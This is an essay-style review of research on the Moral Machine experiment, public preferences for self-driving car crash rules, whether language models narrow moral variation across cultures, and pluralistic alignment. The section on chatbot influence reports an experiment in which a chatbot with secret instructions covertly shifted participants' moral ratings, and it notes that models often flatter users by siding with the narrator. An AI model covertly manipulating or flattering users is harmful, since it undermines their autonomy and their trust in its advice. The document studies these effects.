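The ban on distinctions by age conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no priority should be ready to explain why, because it will face public anger the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child to spare an adult. They don't conclude that the commission was wrong.

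The German rules might not have the same public support in other countries. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, perhaps because they saw more people break rules without punishment. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) adds that even countries well prepared for self-driving cars differ on this point. A rule that protected law-abiding pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers might be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain.

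### Forced choices

The conflict between the German rules and public opinion may partly result from the options the Moral Machine offered. Visitors could choose to kill the old or the young but could not say that the car should ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered in a study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose between two groups, as on the website. Others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

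When people had to choose, 87.7% preferred to save women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. That option mentioned only treating lives equally, while the others mentioned killing, so some people may have chosen it because it sounded as though nobody would die. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study in the United States, in which the equal-treatment option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports the results for age and numbers from both studies.

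| Answer | Two options | Third option, first wording | Third option, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children over elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat children and elderly people equally | Not offered | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more people over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat larger and smaller groups equally | Not offered | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The preference for saving more lives held under both wordings, but only a minority still preferred to save children. This suggests that most people in these two countries might accept the German rule on age.

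The Moral Machine researchers replied in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that the effect of age would then have been close to zero. They also argued that the third option would have sounded less attractive if it had said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

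Their main evidence was unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after a session, could move a slider for each of the nine factors to show how much it should matter. The most common answer was the midpoint, meaning equal treatment, for sex, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers, but most people still favoured the young. The one clear reversal was on social status, where visitors had tended to spare people of high status in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider. The researchers accept that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

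These data don't settle the question about age. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves by moving it. But the answers Bigman and Gray collected also shifted considerably when the wording changed, so neither method shows a firm majority view about age. Perhaps many people don't have a settled view on it until someone asks them.

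"Treating people equally" is also ambiguous. It could mean tossing a coin, which would give everyone the same chance, or it could mean ignoring who the people are. If a car is heading for a woman and can only avoid her by hitting a man, ignoring their sex does not settle whether it should swerve. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) compared three ways for the car to choose: at random, by alternating between victims, or by staying on course. People mainly wanted the car to ignore personal features, and staying on course was the most popular way for it to do so. Under that rule, the woman dies because she is in the car's path. This is close to the German rules, which Savulescu and colleagues read as forbidding a car to swerve into people who are not involved.

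### Preferences and ethics

The philosopher John Harris thinks that public preferences are the wrong place to look, even if the questions were better. In *The Immoral Machine* (Harris, 2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the researchers. They find out what the public prefers, tell buyers and manufacturers that cars which follow those preferences have the best solutions, treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that a car may kill people outside it to protect the people inside. Harris rejects all four steps. He compares the project to polling people to settle the shape of the earth, in a passage that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote.

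Harris is right that a majority can't make a rule morally correct. But the researchers had written that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues say that experts should settle these questions, not referendums, and that the experts should know public opinion so they can either follow it or explain why they haven't. Harris's reading does have some support, because the original article also describes machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what is right and ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

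He also accuses the researchers of ignoring the law. In an English case from 1884, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy, and the court rejected their defence that they had no other way to survive. Harris thinks it equally unacceptable for a car to kill an innocent bystander to save its passengers. Paulo and colleagues answer that a legislature can change the law, and that the sailors were individuals in an emergency, whereas a society is choosing a general rule for accidents it knows will happen. This is a fair reply to the claim that existing law settles the matter, but it does not show that the new law should allow such killings.

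In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques agrees that society is choosing a general rule, and argues that the Moral Machine obscures this. Visitors decide what one car should do once, but she thinks that because an algorithm is a policy and not a person, they should ask what would happen if every car did the same. If cars always swerved away from children and towards the elderly, she says, old people could not safely enter a supermarket car park where children were running about. If cars always mounted the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. She also argues that a rule that sacrificed jaywalkers would amount to the death penalty for a trivial offence.

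The car park example is exaggerated, because cars with working brakes could nearly always stop for everyone. If unavoidable collisions are as rare as most engineers think, old people could still go shopping. But Jaques's argument doesn't depend on how often cars crash. A state that adopts a rule ranking the old below the young tells every old person that it considers their life less worth saving, even if no car ever has to apply the rule. Policymakers can also consider options that the website left out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines.

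The Moral Machine researchers recognise a version of this problem. They point out that a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist shifts a little risk from one person to another whenever it moves sideways in its lane. Suppose ordinary cars would kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but the second gives almost all the benefit to people in cars. Programmers will have to make such choices even if no car ever faces a trolley dilemma, and nobody can tell from the Moral Machine's answers alone which program people would think fair.

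### Who is counted

The researcher Hubert Etienne objects to adding up people's answers at all. He argues, as Rigley (2022) summarises in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, that the visitors were unusually interested in technology, that they gave first reactions without having to defend them, and that societies don't normally decide by vote which people may be killed. Etienne concludes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

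This is too strong as a general claim, because adding up fairly unreliable votes can produce a reliable answer under Condorcet's assumptions. But we can't check that those assumptions hold for moral questions. On social status, the visitors' choices favoured a group that many of them did not want to favour when asked directly, and collecting more choices would not have corrected that bias.

Even if we accept that votes should count, the result may depend on whose votes we collect. Suppose that 70% of people in region A want cars to spare the young, but only 20% in region B do. If B provides a share b of the sample, then

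pooled support = 0.7 × (1 − b) + 0.2 × b = 0.7 − 0.5b

The rule passes with 65% pooled support if a tenth of the sample comes from B, but fails with 45% if half does. The result changes when B's share passes 40%, even though opinions in both regions stay the same.

This could easily happen with a voluntary website. The 130 countries in the cluster analysis each had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. If half the people the cars will endanger live in B, but few of those in B have fast internet connections, the website could show 65% support for a rule that most of the endangered people oppose. Collecting more answers from A would make the figure look more precise and bring it closer to 70%.

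A representative sample would correct this mistake, but someone must still decide what it should represent. Counting every person equally would give populous countries the most influence, while counting every country equally would give someone in Iceland far more influence than someone in India. We could also count only people who use the roads where the cars will drive. None of these choices is neutral, and we can't use the survey to choose between them.

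Separate rules for A and B would give most people in each region what they want. A car could change its rule at the border, just as drivers change sides of the road between France and Britain. But driving on the left harms nobody as long as everyone does it, while a rule about whom to kill always puts somebody at a disadvantage. Elderly people in region A would still be worse off because of their neighbours' preference, and 30% of people in A would still oppose the rule.

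Some computer scientists have tried to build a voting system into the car. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) describes a 2018 proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues, who estimated how much weight each Moral Machine participant gave to different factors and used the average weights to decide new dilemmas. A car could then decide what to do in an accident instantly, without asking anyone.

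Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton found that averaging gives minorities less than proportional influence. Suppose that 70% of people give a factor a weight of +1 and the other 30% give it −1. The average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is positive, so whenever that factor decides the case, the majority wins and the minority never gets its way. The minority does better when the two groups mostly agree, but its influence is still less than proportional. The majority may be able to remove even that influence by exaggerating its preferences.

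Choosing one person's weights at random for each decision would give the minority its 30%. But as Feffer notes, people may not want to be subject to the choices of a stranger whom a computer picked at random. Voting also leaves no room for people to argue and change their minds, which Etienne thinks they should do.

### Collective reflective equilibrium in practice

Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to use public preferences without letting them decide the matter. They think Harris goes too far in dismissing those preferences, because philosophers also rely on intuitions and disagree with one another, and because public support counts in favour of a policy in a democracy. They call their five-step method "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", after Rawls's method for individuals.

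1. Collect the public's preferences about a specific question, through large surveys and, where possible, smaller groups such as citizens' juries.
2. Screen the answers. People should have understood the question and had time to think, their answers should not depend on wording or order, and the sample should represent the whole population. Where possible, check what people say against what they do.
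3. Gather the ethical theories, principles and professional guidelines that bear on the question.
4. Compare them with the screened preferences, to see which preferences have the support of several theories and which have none.
5. Recommend a policy. If a preference is widespread and several theories support it, it should carry great weight. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers should ignore it, however popular it is.

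In Rawls's method, a person keeps revising both their principles and their judgements. Here the policymakers leave the theories unchanged and only look for the policy that fits them best, so they can reach a decision without settling a centuries-old philosophical argument.

Savulescu and colleagues judged, for example, that the preference for sparing the young passed the screening. The sample was skewed, but many thousands of older people and women had answered, and they also preferred to spare the young. Visitors who read a description and those who only saw pictures gave similar answers. The researchers then compared the preference with three theories. A Kantian view like the German commission's would reject it, because on that view everyone has equal dignity. A utilitarian would usually support it, because a younger person has more life ahead. A contractualist would ask what we would choose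 if we didn't know whether we were the younger or the older person, and would probably favour the younger, at least when the difference in age was large.

Savulescu and colleagues also cite a study that asked people which of two infants to save. Participants favoured the infant who would live much longer, but they tended to prefer tossing a coin when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might spare a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They present this as a subject for further deliberation. They are firmer in rejecting sex as a reason for sparing someone, since all three theories reject it. They also accept the preference for saving more lives, which utilitarians and contractualists support.

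The screening step should probably have been stricter. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the preference for the young depends heavily on which options people see, and Savulescu and colleagues intended the screening to catch such effects. The preference for saving more lives would have passed a stricter screening too.

The third step has a more serious weakness, because somebody has to choose the theories. Savulescu and colleagues favour those that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, and the three they apply all come from Western philosophy. A Confucian might think a society owes its elders special respect and want that principle included. If policymakers left it out, they would repeat the mistake Herskovits feared in the Universal Declaration. They could correct this, because the method lets them give extra weight to principles widely shared in the population,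 but two countries that did so might reach different policies.

Counting theories also has some of the problems of counting votes. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which people who did not know their own position often chose much as a utilitarian would. If utilitarian and contractualist reasoning tend to give the same answers for the same reasons, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated theories. The method is still better than a poll because policymakers must explain why they followed some preferences and ignored others, and critics can challenge the explanation.

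### Letting owners choose

People disagree widely, but Savulescu and colleagues reject letting each owner set the rule for their own car, mainly because of what people say they would buy. In an earlier survey by the Moral Machine group, 76% of participants preferred cars in general to save the most lives. But when they rated their willingness to buy particular cars on a scale from 1 to 100, a car that would protect them and their family scored 50 and one that would sacrifice them scored 19.

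This creates a collective action problem. Each owner is safer in a car that protects its passengers no matter who else is harmed. But if everyone buys such a car, more people die in total, and the owners are in greater danger whenever they walk. Owners could also set their cars to favour people like themselves, which would put members of a small minority in danger from almost every car on the road. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments should set the rules and, if necessary, pay or compel people to accept them.

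Participants in the same survey were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives. If self-driving cars prevented many ordinary accidents, a rule that discouraged people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevented in the rare cases it governed. A government might then reasonably accept a less demanding rule, such as one that never made a car swerve to kill its own passengers. But it should not let owners choose which people outside the car to sacrifice, because pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy.

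## Whether language models narrow moral variation

A chatbot can change what people think is right, whereas a self-driving car only applies a rule. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, and some of them ask for advice about a family quarrel or an unfaithful friend.

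People who worry that language models narrow moral variation may mean that the models' answers vary less than people's do, that the answers lean towards some cultures, or that users' moral judgments are becoming more alike. These claims need separate evidence, because every chatbot could give the same Western answer to a question about divorce without changing anyone's mind.

### How much the answers vary

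On one Reddit forum, people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from it, including one from a parent of two who could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but didn't want to. They had 51,776 human judgements, about 32 for each dilemma. They then put each dilemma to ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, as many times as people had judged it, and calculated

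mismatch = | share of people who accept the act − share of the model's answers that accept it |

If 60% of people accept what the parent did, and a model accepts it in 95% of its answers, the mismatch is 0.35. The GPT models had the lowest average mismatch, at 0.25. All the models matched people's judgments well where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the GPT models' mismatch rose to about 0.34, and even the best models often kept giving the same verdict.

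The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, but the models' reasons were much more concentrated on a few common values, especially autonomy (22.3% of mentions, compared with 5.5% for people).

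This comparison is a little unfair because it sets one model against about 32 people, and a single Reddit user who answered the same question 32 times would repeat herself too. Russo and colleagues tried telling the models to answer as people of different ages and sexes, but this did not improve on the GPT models' ordinary answers. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the average mismatch only to 0.22. The unfairness matters less for users, because a person who asks a chatbot usually gets one model's answer, whereas those who posted a dilemma on the forum heard from about 42 strangers on average.

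Reddit users are not a sample of humanity, so we need other studies to compare cultures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, told each of 18 models to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as someone from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand in turn. For each pair of countries, they calculated

difference = √(sum of squared gaps between the two sets of answers) / √(sum of squared largest possible gaps)

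They then averaged across the ten pairs of countries. The score runs from 0 to 100, where 0 means that all five countries gave identical answers.

| Who answered | Released | Average difference between countries |
|---|---|---|
| People in the five countries | – | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 28.4 |
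| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 25.1 |

None of the 18 models reached the human score, and newer models did not reliably come closer to it. The models' scores may be too high, since Xu and colleagues found that chance variation in a model's answers alone could produce a score of 7 to 15. But the human score may also be too high, because Xu and colleagues represented each country by its most common answer. If 51% of Brazilians and 49% of Mexicans said yes to a question, and the rest said no, the two countries would count as complete opposites. So the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

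Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, found more variation between models. He gave publicly downloadable models a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and told them to answer from 19 cultural perspectives. Mistral 7B gave detectably different answers for different cultures on only 2 of the 36 questions, Llama 3.1 8B on 21, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 34. Münker concludes that language models homogenize moral diversity, but Qwen 2.5 7B is an exception. It also came closest to the human answers overall, closer than a version of Qwen ten times its size. Narrow answers therefore seem avoidable, and larger models do not necessarily give more varied ones.

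### Which cultures the answers resemble

Most users type a question in their own language without asking the chatbot to answer as, say, a Nigerian, and they might hope that the answer will fit their own society. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether GPT-4o mini's answers do. They asked the model whether 13 kinds of act could be justified, using the wording and languages of the World Values Survey and a similar European survey, and compared its answers with those of people in each country.

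The models' answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. They made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than the surveys did, but made countries within each group look slightly more different, unless those countries shared a language. The pattern varied by topic.

| Topic | GPT-4o mini's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Tax evasion, fare dodging, false benefit claims, bribery | Stricter, and nearly the same for every country |
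| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Much less varied, and close to the range of Western opinion |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting than people outside the West, with no consistent shift for Western countries |
| Political violence | More accepting, and more varied between countries |

The last row is the clearest evidence against a general narrowing. People in all the countries tended to reject political violence, so the model created disagreement where there had been little. The second row best fits the idea of a Western lean, though Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about it. In one passage they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but Western respondents were more accepting, so answers close to theirs should be more permissive.

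Some of the convergence also comes from the method, which uses language as a proxy for country. In Kenya, 86% of the survey questionnaires were in English, so most of the "Kenyan" score comes from the same English answers that represent Britain. The method is therefore a poor test of what the model could say about Kenya, but it is a better guide to ordinary use, since a Kenyan who types in English and doesn't mention where she lives may well get the same advice as a Londoner.

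In an article in The Jakarta Post, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin of the University of Puget Sound describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the same subjects in English and Indonesian. One was *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" but which also involves awareness of one's place among other people, such as elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but when he only used the word in a story, all three treated *malu* as a private feeling. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

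Barkin's article gives examples rather than counts, and he decided himself which answers reflected an Indonesian outlook. Indonesians also disagree with one another. A young woman in Jakarta whose family is pressing her to marry might welcome advice to put her own wishes first, even if her grandmother would consider it American.

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Aliah Zewail and three other psychologists tested whether models know what people in different countries value. They asked models to predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that they used Llama models, Gemini models and versions of GPT up to GPT-4o, and compared the predictions with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated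 how much Americans, Canadians and Australians cared about moral matters, and underestimated how much Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians did. The underestimates remained when the researchers surveyed people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in the same languages.

These are errors in predicting other people's values, so they don't show what advice the models would give. They also don't necessarily make countries look more alike, because a wrong prediction can exaggerate a difference as easily as hide one. But a model that underestimates how much Moroccans care about purity is likely to give a foreigner a poor account of why a Moroccan family objects to a marriage.

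Barkin says that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect language in a disagreement at work, while Western models recommend raising the matter directly in private. However, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, found a preference shared by one Chinese and two Western models. They had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. All three favoured options that served exploration and personal growth over options that served kindness and connection with others. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models with human advisers, who might have leaned the same way.

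All these measurements depend on how researchers ask. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models also tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" and to prefer inaction. Researchers could easily mistake these tendencies for a moral view. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of their options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same, so their result is fairly safe from effects of option order, though not from every effect of wording.

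The lean toward Western opinion may also be weakening. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many older or smaller models' answers had a near-zero or negative correlation with people's answers in moral surveys, while more advanced models trained to follow instructions did considerably better but still matched Western opinion best.

### Whether a chatbot's advice changes people's judgements

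In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers and asked whether it would be right to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. In the results, published in 2023, 63% of those who had read an answer for the sacrifice approved of pushing him, compared with 25% of those who had read an answer against it.

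Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence on moral judgments. They ran a new experiment with 1,269 people, in which some saw the full answer and others saw only the recommendation. They told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor", without mentioning ChatGPT.

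| Share who approved of pushing the man | Advice to sacrifice one | Advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

Neither the argument nor the source of the advice made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that lets them escape it. If so, the advice changed judgements without working through reasons, and so failed one of the tests for a good means of changing moral intuitions.

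In their experiment, Krügel and colleagues analysed only participants who could correctly identify the advice and its source, so the effect on inattentive people may be smaller. They gave every participant advice, so we can't tell how far either recommendation moved people from what they would otherwise have said. They also note that ChatGPT later stopped recommending either choice in the trolley dilemma.

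Influence alone does not make people agree. If a share p of users approve of pushing the man, the chance that two randomly chosen users disagree is 2p(1 − p). Suppose that ChatGPT gives half its users advice with arguments for pushing him, and the other half advice with arguments against. About 48.5% of users will then approve, and two users will disagree 50% of the time, the maximum possible. If all users get the advice against, 27% will approve and two users will disagree 39% of the time. The inconsistent ChatGPT of 2022 could therefore have divided its users, while a more consistent chatbot would be more likely to bring them closer to agreement.

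Teng and colleagues tested whether such influence lasts. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For four other acts, participants talked with a second chatbot about something other than morality.

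Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating of acts they had first judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. The average for acts first judged mildly, based on 26 participants, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

Part of this movement could have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low rating often give a less extreme one the next time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, though the neutral conversations alone could not, since they covered a mixture of acts that people had rated high and low. They did not compare the chatbot with a human persuader, so their suggestion that its influence lasts longer than other people's is speculative. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how severely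 participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers, so some people may have changed their ratings without changing much else.

Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. This doesn't follow, because people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person just as much. But the participants did not know about the secret instructions, and a company that used such instructions on its customers would fail the test of letting people see the influence.

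Neither experiment compared cultures or measured whether participants came to agree with one another, so their results show only that one step in the process is possible.

### How a shared chatbot could make people more alike

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe how the whole process might work:

1. A model learns to predict likely words from text in which English and the views of richer societies are overrepresented, so it favours common expressions and opinions over rare ones.
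2. Companies then train it to give answers that people rate as helpful, which can reduce variety further.
3. Millions of people use the same few models for writing and advice, and adopt some of the wording and ideas.
4. What they write becomes part of the public conversation, and companies also use text from existing models to train new ones, so the next models learn from a narrower range.

Much of the evidence that Sourati and colleagues review for this loop concerns writing style. They cite findings that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that college application essays written by models vary less than those written by students. But a man who uses a chatbot to polish a condolence letter may sound like everyone else without changing his moral views, such as his belief that his brother was wrong to miss the funeral.

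Other studies in the review come closer to moral judgement. In one, people who wrote with the help of a deliberately biased model later gave survey answers closer to its bias. In another, Indian participants who used a model to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans. The Indian study is more relevant to cultural convergence, but it examined what people wrote while the model was making suggestions, so it does not show that their views on food or morality changed afterwards.

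People may also encourage the narrowing by preferring its results. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that people from 14 combinations of language and culture drew from stories, and compared them with morals written by models including GPT-4o and Gemini. The models' morals varied much less between languages and relied on fewer values, yet human evaluators preferred them, perhaps because a moral that offends nobody is easy to like. If companies train models on such preferences, they could unintentionally make the answers narrower.

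Whether users then become more alike depends on who uses the chatbot and what it tells them. Suppose that a Dane rates the acceptability of divorce at 8 out of 10 and an Egyptian rates it at 2. Both consult a chatbot whose answers amount to a 7, and each moves a fraction w of the way towards it:

new rating = old rating + w × (7 − old rating)

With w = 0.1, the Dane moves to 7.9 and the Egyptian to 2.5, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4. In general, the gap shrinks by the fraction w. The Egyptian moves five times as far because she started further from the chatbot's answer. If chatbots' answers lean Western, non-Western users would therefore change their views more than Western users.

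But if only the Dane uses the chatbot, and its answers correspond to a 10, she will move to 8.2 and the gap will grow. The gap will also remain if the chatbot agrees with each of them. Russo and colleagues note that models often flatter users by siding with whoever tells the story, which is why they rewrote the Reddit dilemmas before testing the models. Such flattery could reinforce people's existing views and preserve moral differences, including those that rest on mistakes.

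### Exposure to unfamiliar views

A chatbot can also introduce people to moral views they would never otherwise meet. Sourati and colleagues accept that a model can simulate a wider range of perspectives than any one person can. The widow whose village elders denied her land could privately ask a chatbot how other societies treat widows and what arguments people there give. Its answers may cover a narrower range of views than exists worldwide, but still a much broader range than the elders hold.

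How much a user learns about a foreign morality from a chatbot depends on whether she asks and how accurate the answers are. Xu and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since the best model preserved about four fifths of the measured difference between countries when told to speak for each one. The errors that Zewail and her colleagues found are less encouraging. If a chatbot describes a foreign morality through a stereotype, its user may become more confident about people she still doesn't understand.

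Users may also interpret what they read in their own way. Barkin cites research by the anthropologist Brian Larkin, who found that Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano understood Bollywood films as supporting Islamic ideas of proper conduct. Barkin doubts that people will reinterpret chatbot advice this way, because viewers know that a Bollywood film comes from India, while advice in fluent Indonesian shows no sign of its American assumptions. His argument is plausible, but he did not test it on users.

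A language model can expose each person to more moral views while reducing the number of views in the world. Suppose ten isolated villages each have a different view about what children owe their parents. If all ten start using a chatbot that explains the same four views, every villager will hear of at least three new ones. But if the villagers gradually adopt the views they hear most about, the six that the chatbot leaves out may disappear. Someone who values variation because it gives individuals choices might welcome this change, while someone who values the different ways of life themselves would have reason to regret it.

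No study has shown that language models make moral intuitions converge across cultures in the long run. Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies of how models affect thinking are lacking, and Teng and colleagues followed people in one city for only about two weeks. The World Values Survey shows growing differences between countries, but those data don't settle the question because they end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. A better test would give people in several countries regular access to the same chatbot for a year or more, then compare the spread of their moral judgements with that of similar people who did not use it. Researchers would also need to check whether participants had weighed the chatbot's arguments or just copied its verdicts.

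## How an AI system could serve people who disagree morally

A company whose chatbot gives moral advice around the world must decide how much its answers should differ between users, and who should choose the values behind them. Researchers are often vague about this. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. When annotators labelled each paper's goal for model behaviour, they most often chose "underspecified", and papers often did not make clear whose judgements should count.

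A developer could choose among four designs.

| Design | Who chooses the values | What varies between users | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for all | The developer, or people it consults | Advice, but only when the facts differ | All the moral principles |
| Common core with local adaptation | The developer chooses the core, and communities or users choose the rest | Priorities outside the core | The core, such as a ban on helping to enslave people |
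| Several views | Whoever decides which views or which population to represent | Nothing by design, though a short answer may vary by chance | The range or mixture of views |
| Separate models | The government or community that builds each model | Potentially everything, between models | Whatever each builder fixes for its own users |

A developer can also combine these designs, for example by building a national model that presents several views.

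### Fair principles instead of the true morality

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that developers should not try to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No existing moral theory is likely to be the whole truth, because each gives answers that seem badly wrong in some cases or leaves too many cases undecided.
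2. Even if we found the true theory, we probably couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value.
3. A developer who built AI on a single moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it. With a powerful technology, this could become a form of domination.
4. So developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair while they continue to disagree about morality.

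Gabriel's argument is compatible with the existence of moral truths, but its third step won't persuade everyone. If we know that slavery is wrong, stopping a slaveholder hardly seems like domination, even though he disagrees. The step is more convincing for questions on which reasonable people differ. Gabriel also accepts that developers may need to prevent some oppressive uses of AI even where most of a society approves.

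Gabriel suggests three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, and human rights are his main candidate. Rights against violence have wide support but give an AI system little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. He cites a survey of 84 documents that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but interpretations of these principles differed between documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

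Another way is to ask which principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off people in the world. Alternatively, people could vote on the principles. This would give the result more legitimacy, but someone must first decide who votes and how to count the votes. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that these are moral decisions too, so a developer who collects people's preferences is still making moral decisions, only less visibly.

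All three approaches assume that people are free and equal. Someone who believes in a divinely ordained hierarchy would reject that assumption, as they would reject Rawls's. So Gabriel's approach is not neutral between all moralities, but it requires people to accept much less than a complete moral theory would.

Gabriel also explains why developers should not simply follow each society's principles, as separate national models might. Some of these principles permit oppression. Even decent groups come into conflict because they disagree about what is right, as Greene's herders did. And a global technology may be hard to divide up by country. The internet, for example, has kept many of its original design principles even though governments have tried to control it locally.

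### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people with conflicting values, rather than systems that follow one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it.

The first, which they call Overton pluralism, requires a model to give all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Developers may exclude some answers on other grounds, such as safety. To find the range of reasonable answers, developers could survey people, group similar answers, and keep those with enough support.

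This procedure could have served the first abolitionists badly. In a slave-owning society, a survey would have placed the defence of slavery well within the range and might have left abolition out. The part of the definition about evidence could have brought abolition back in, but only if whoever applied it recognised the strength of the arguments for it. A developer who lowers the threshold to include more minorities will have the opposite problem, since poorly supported answers may then seem respectable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they say that current models do this poorly.

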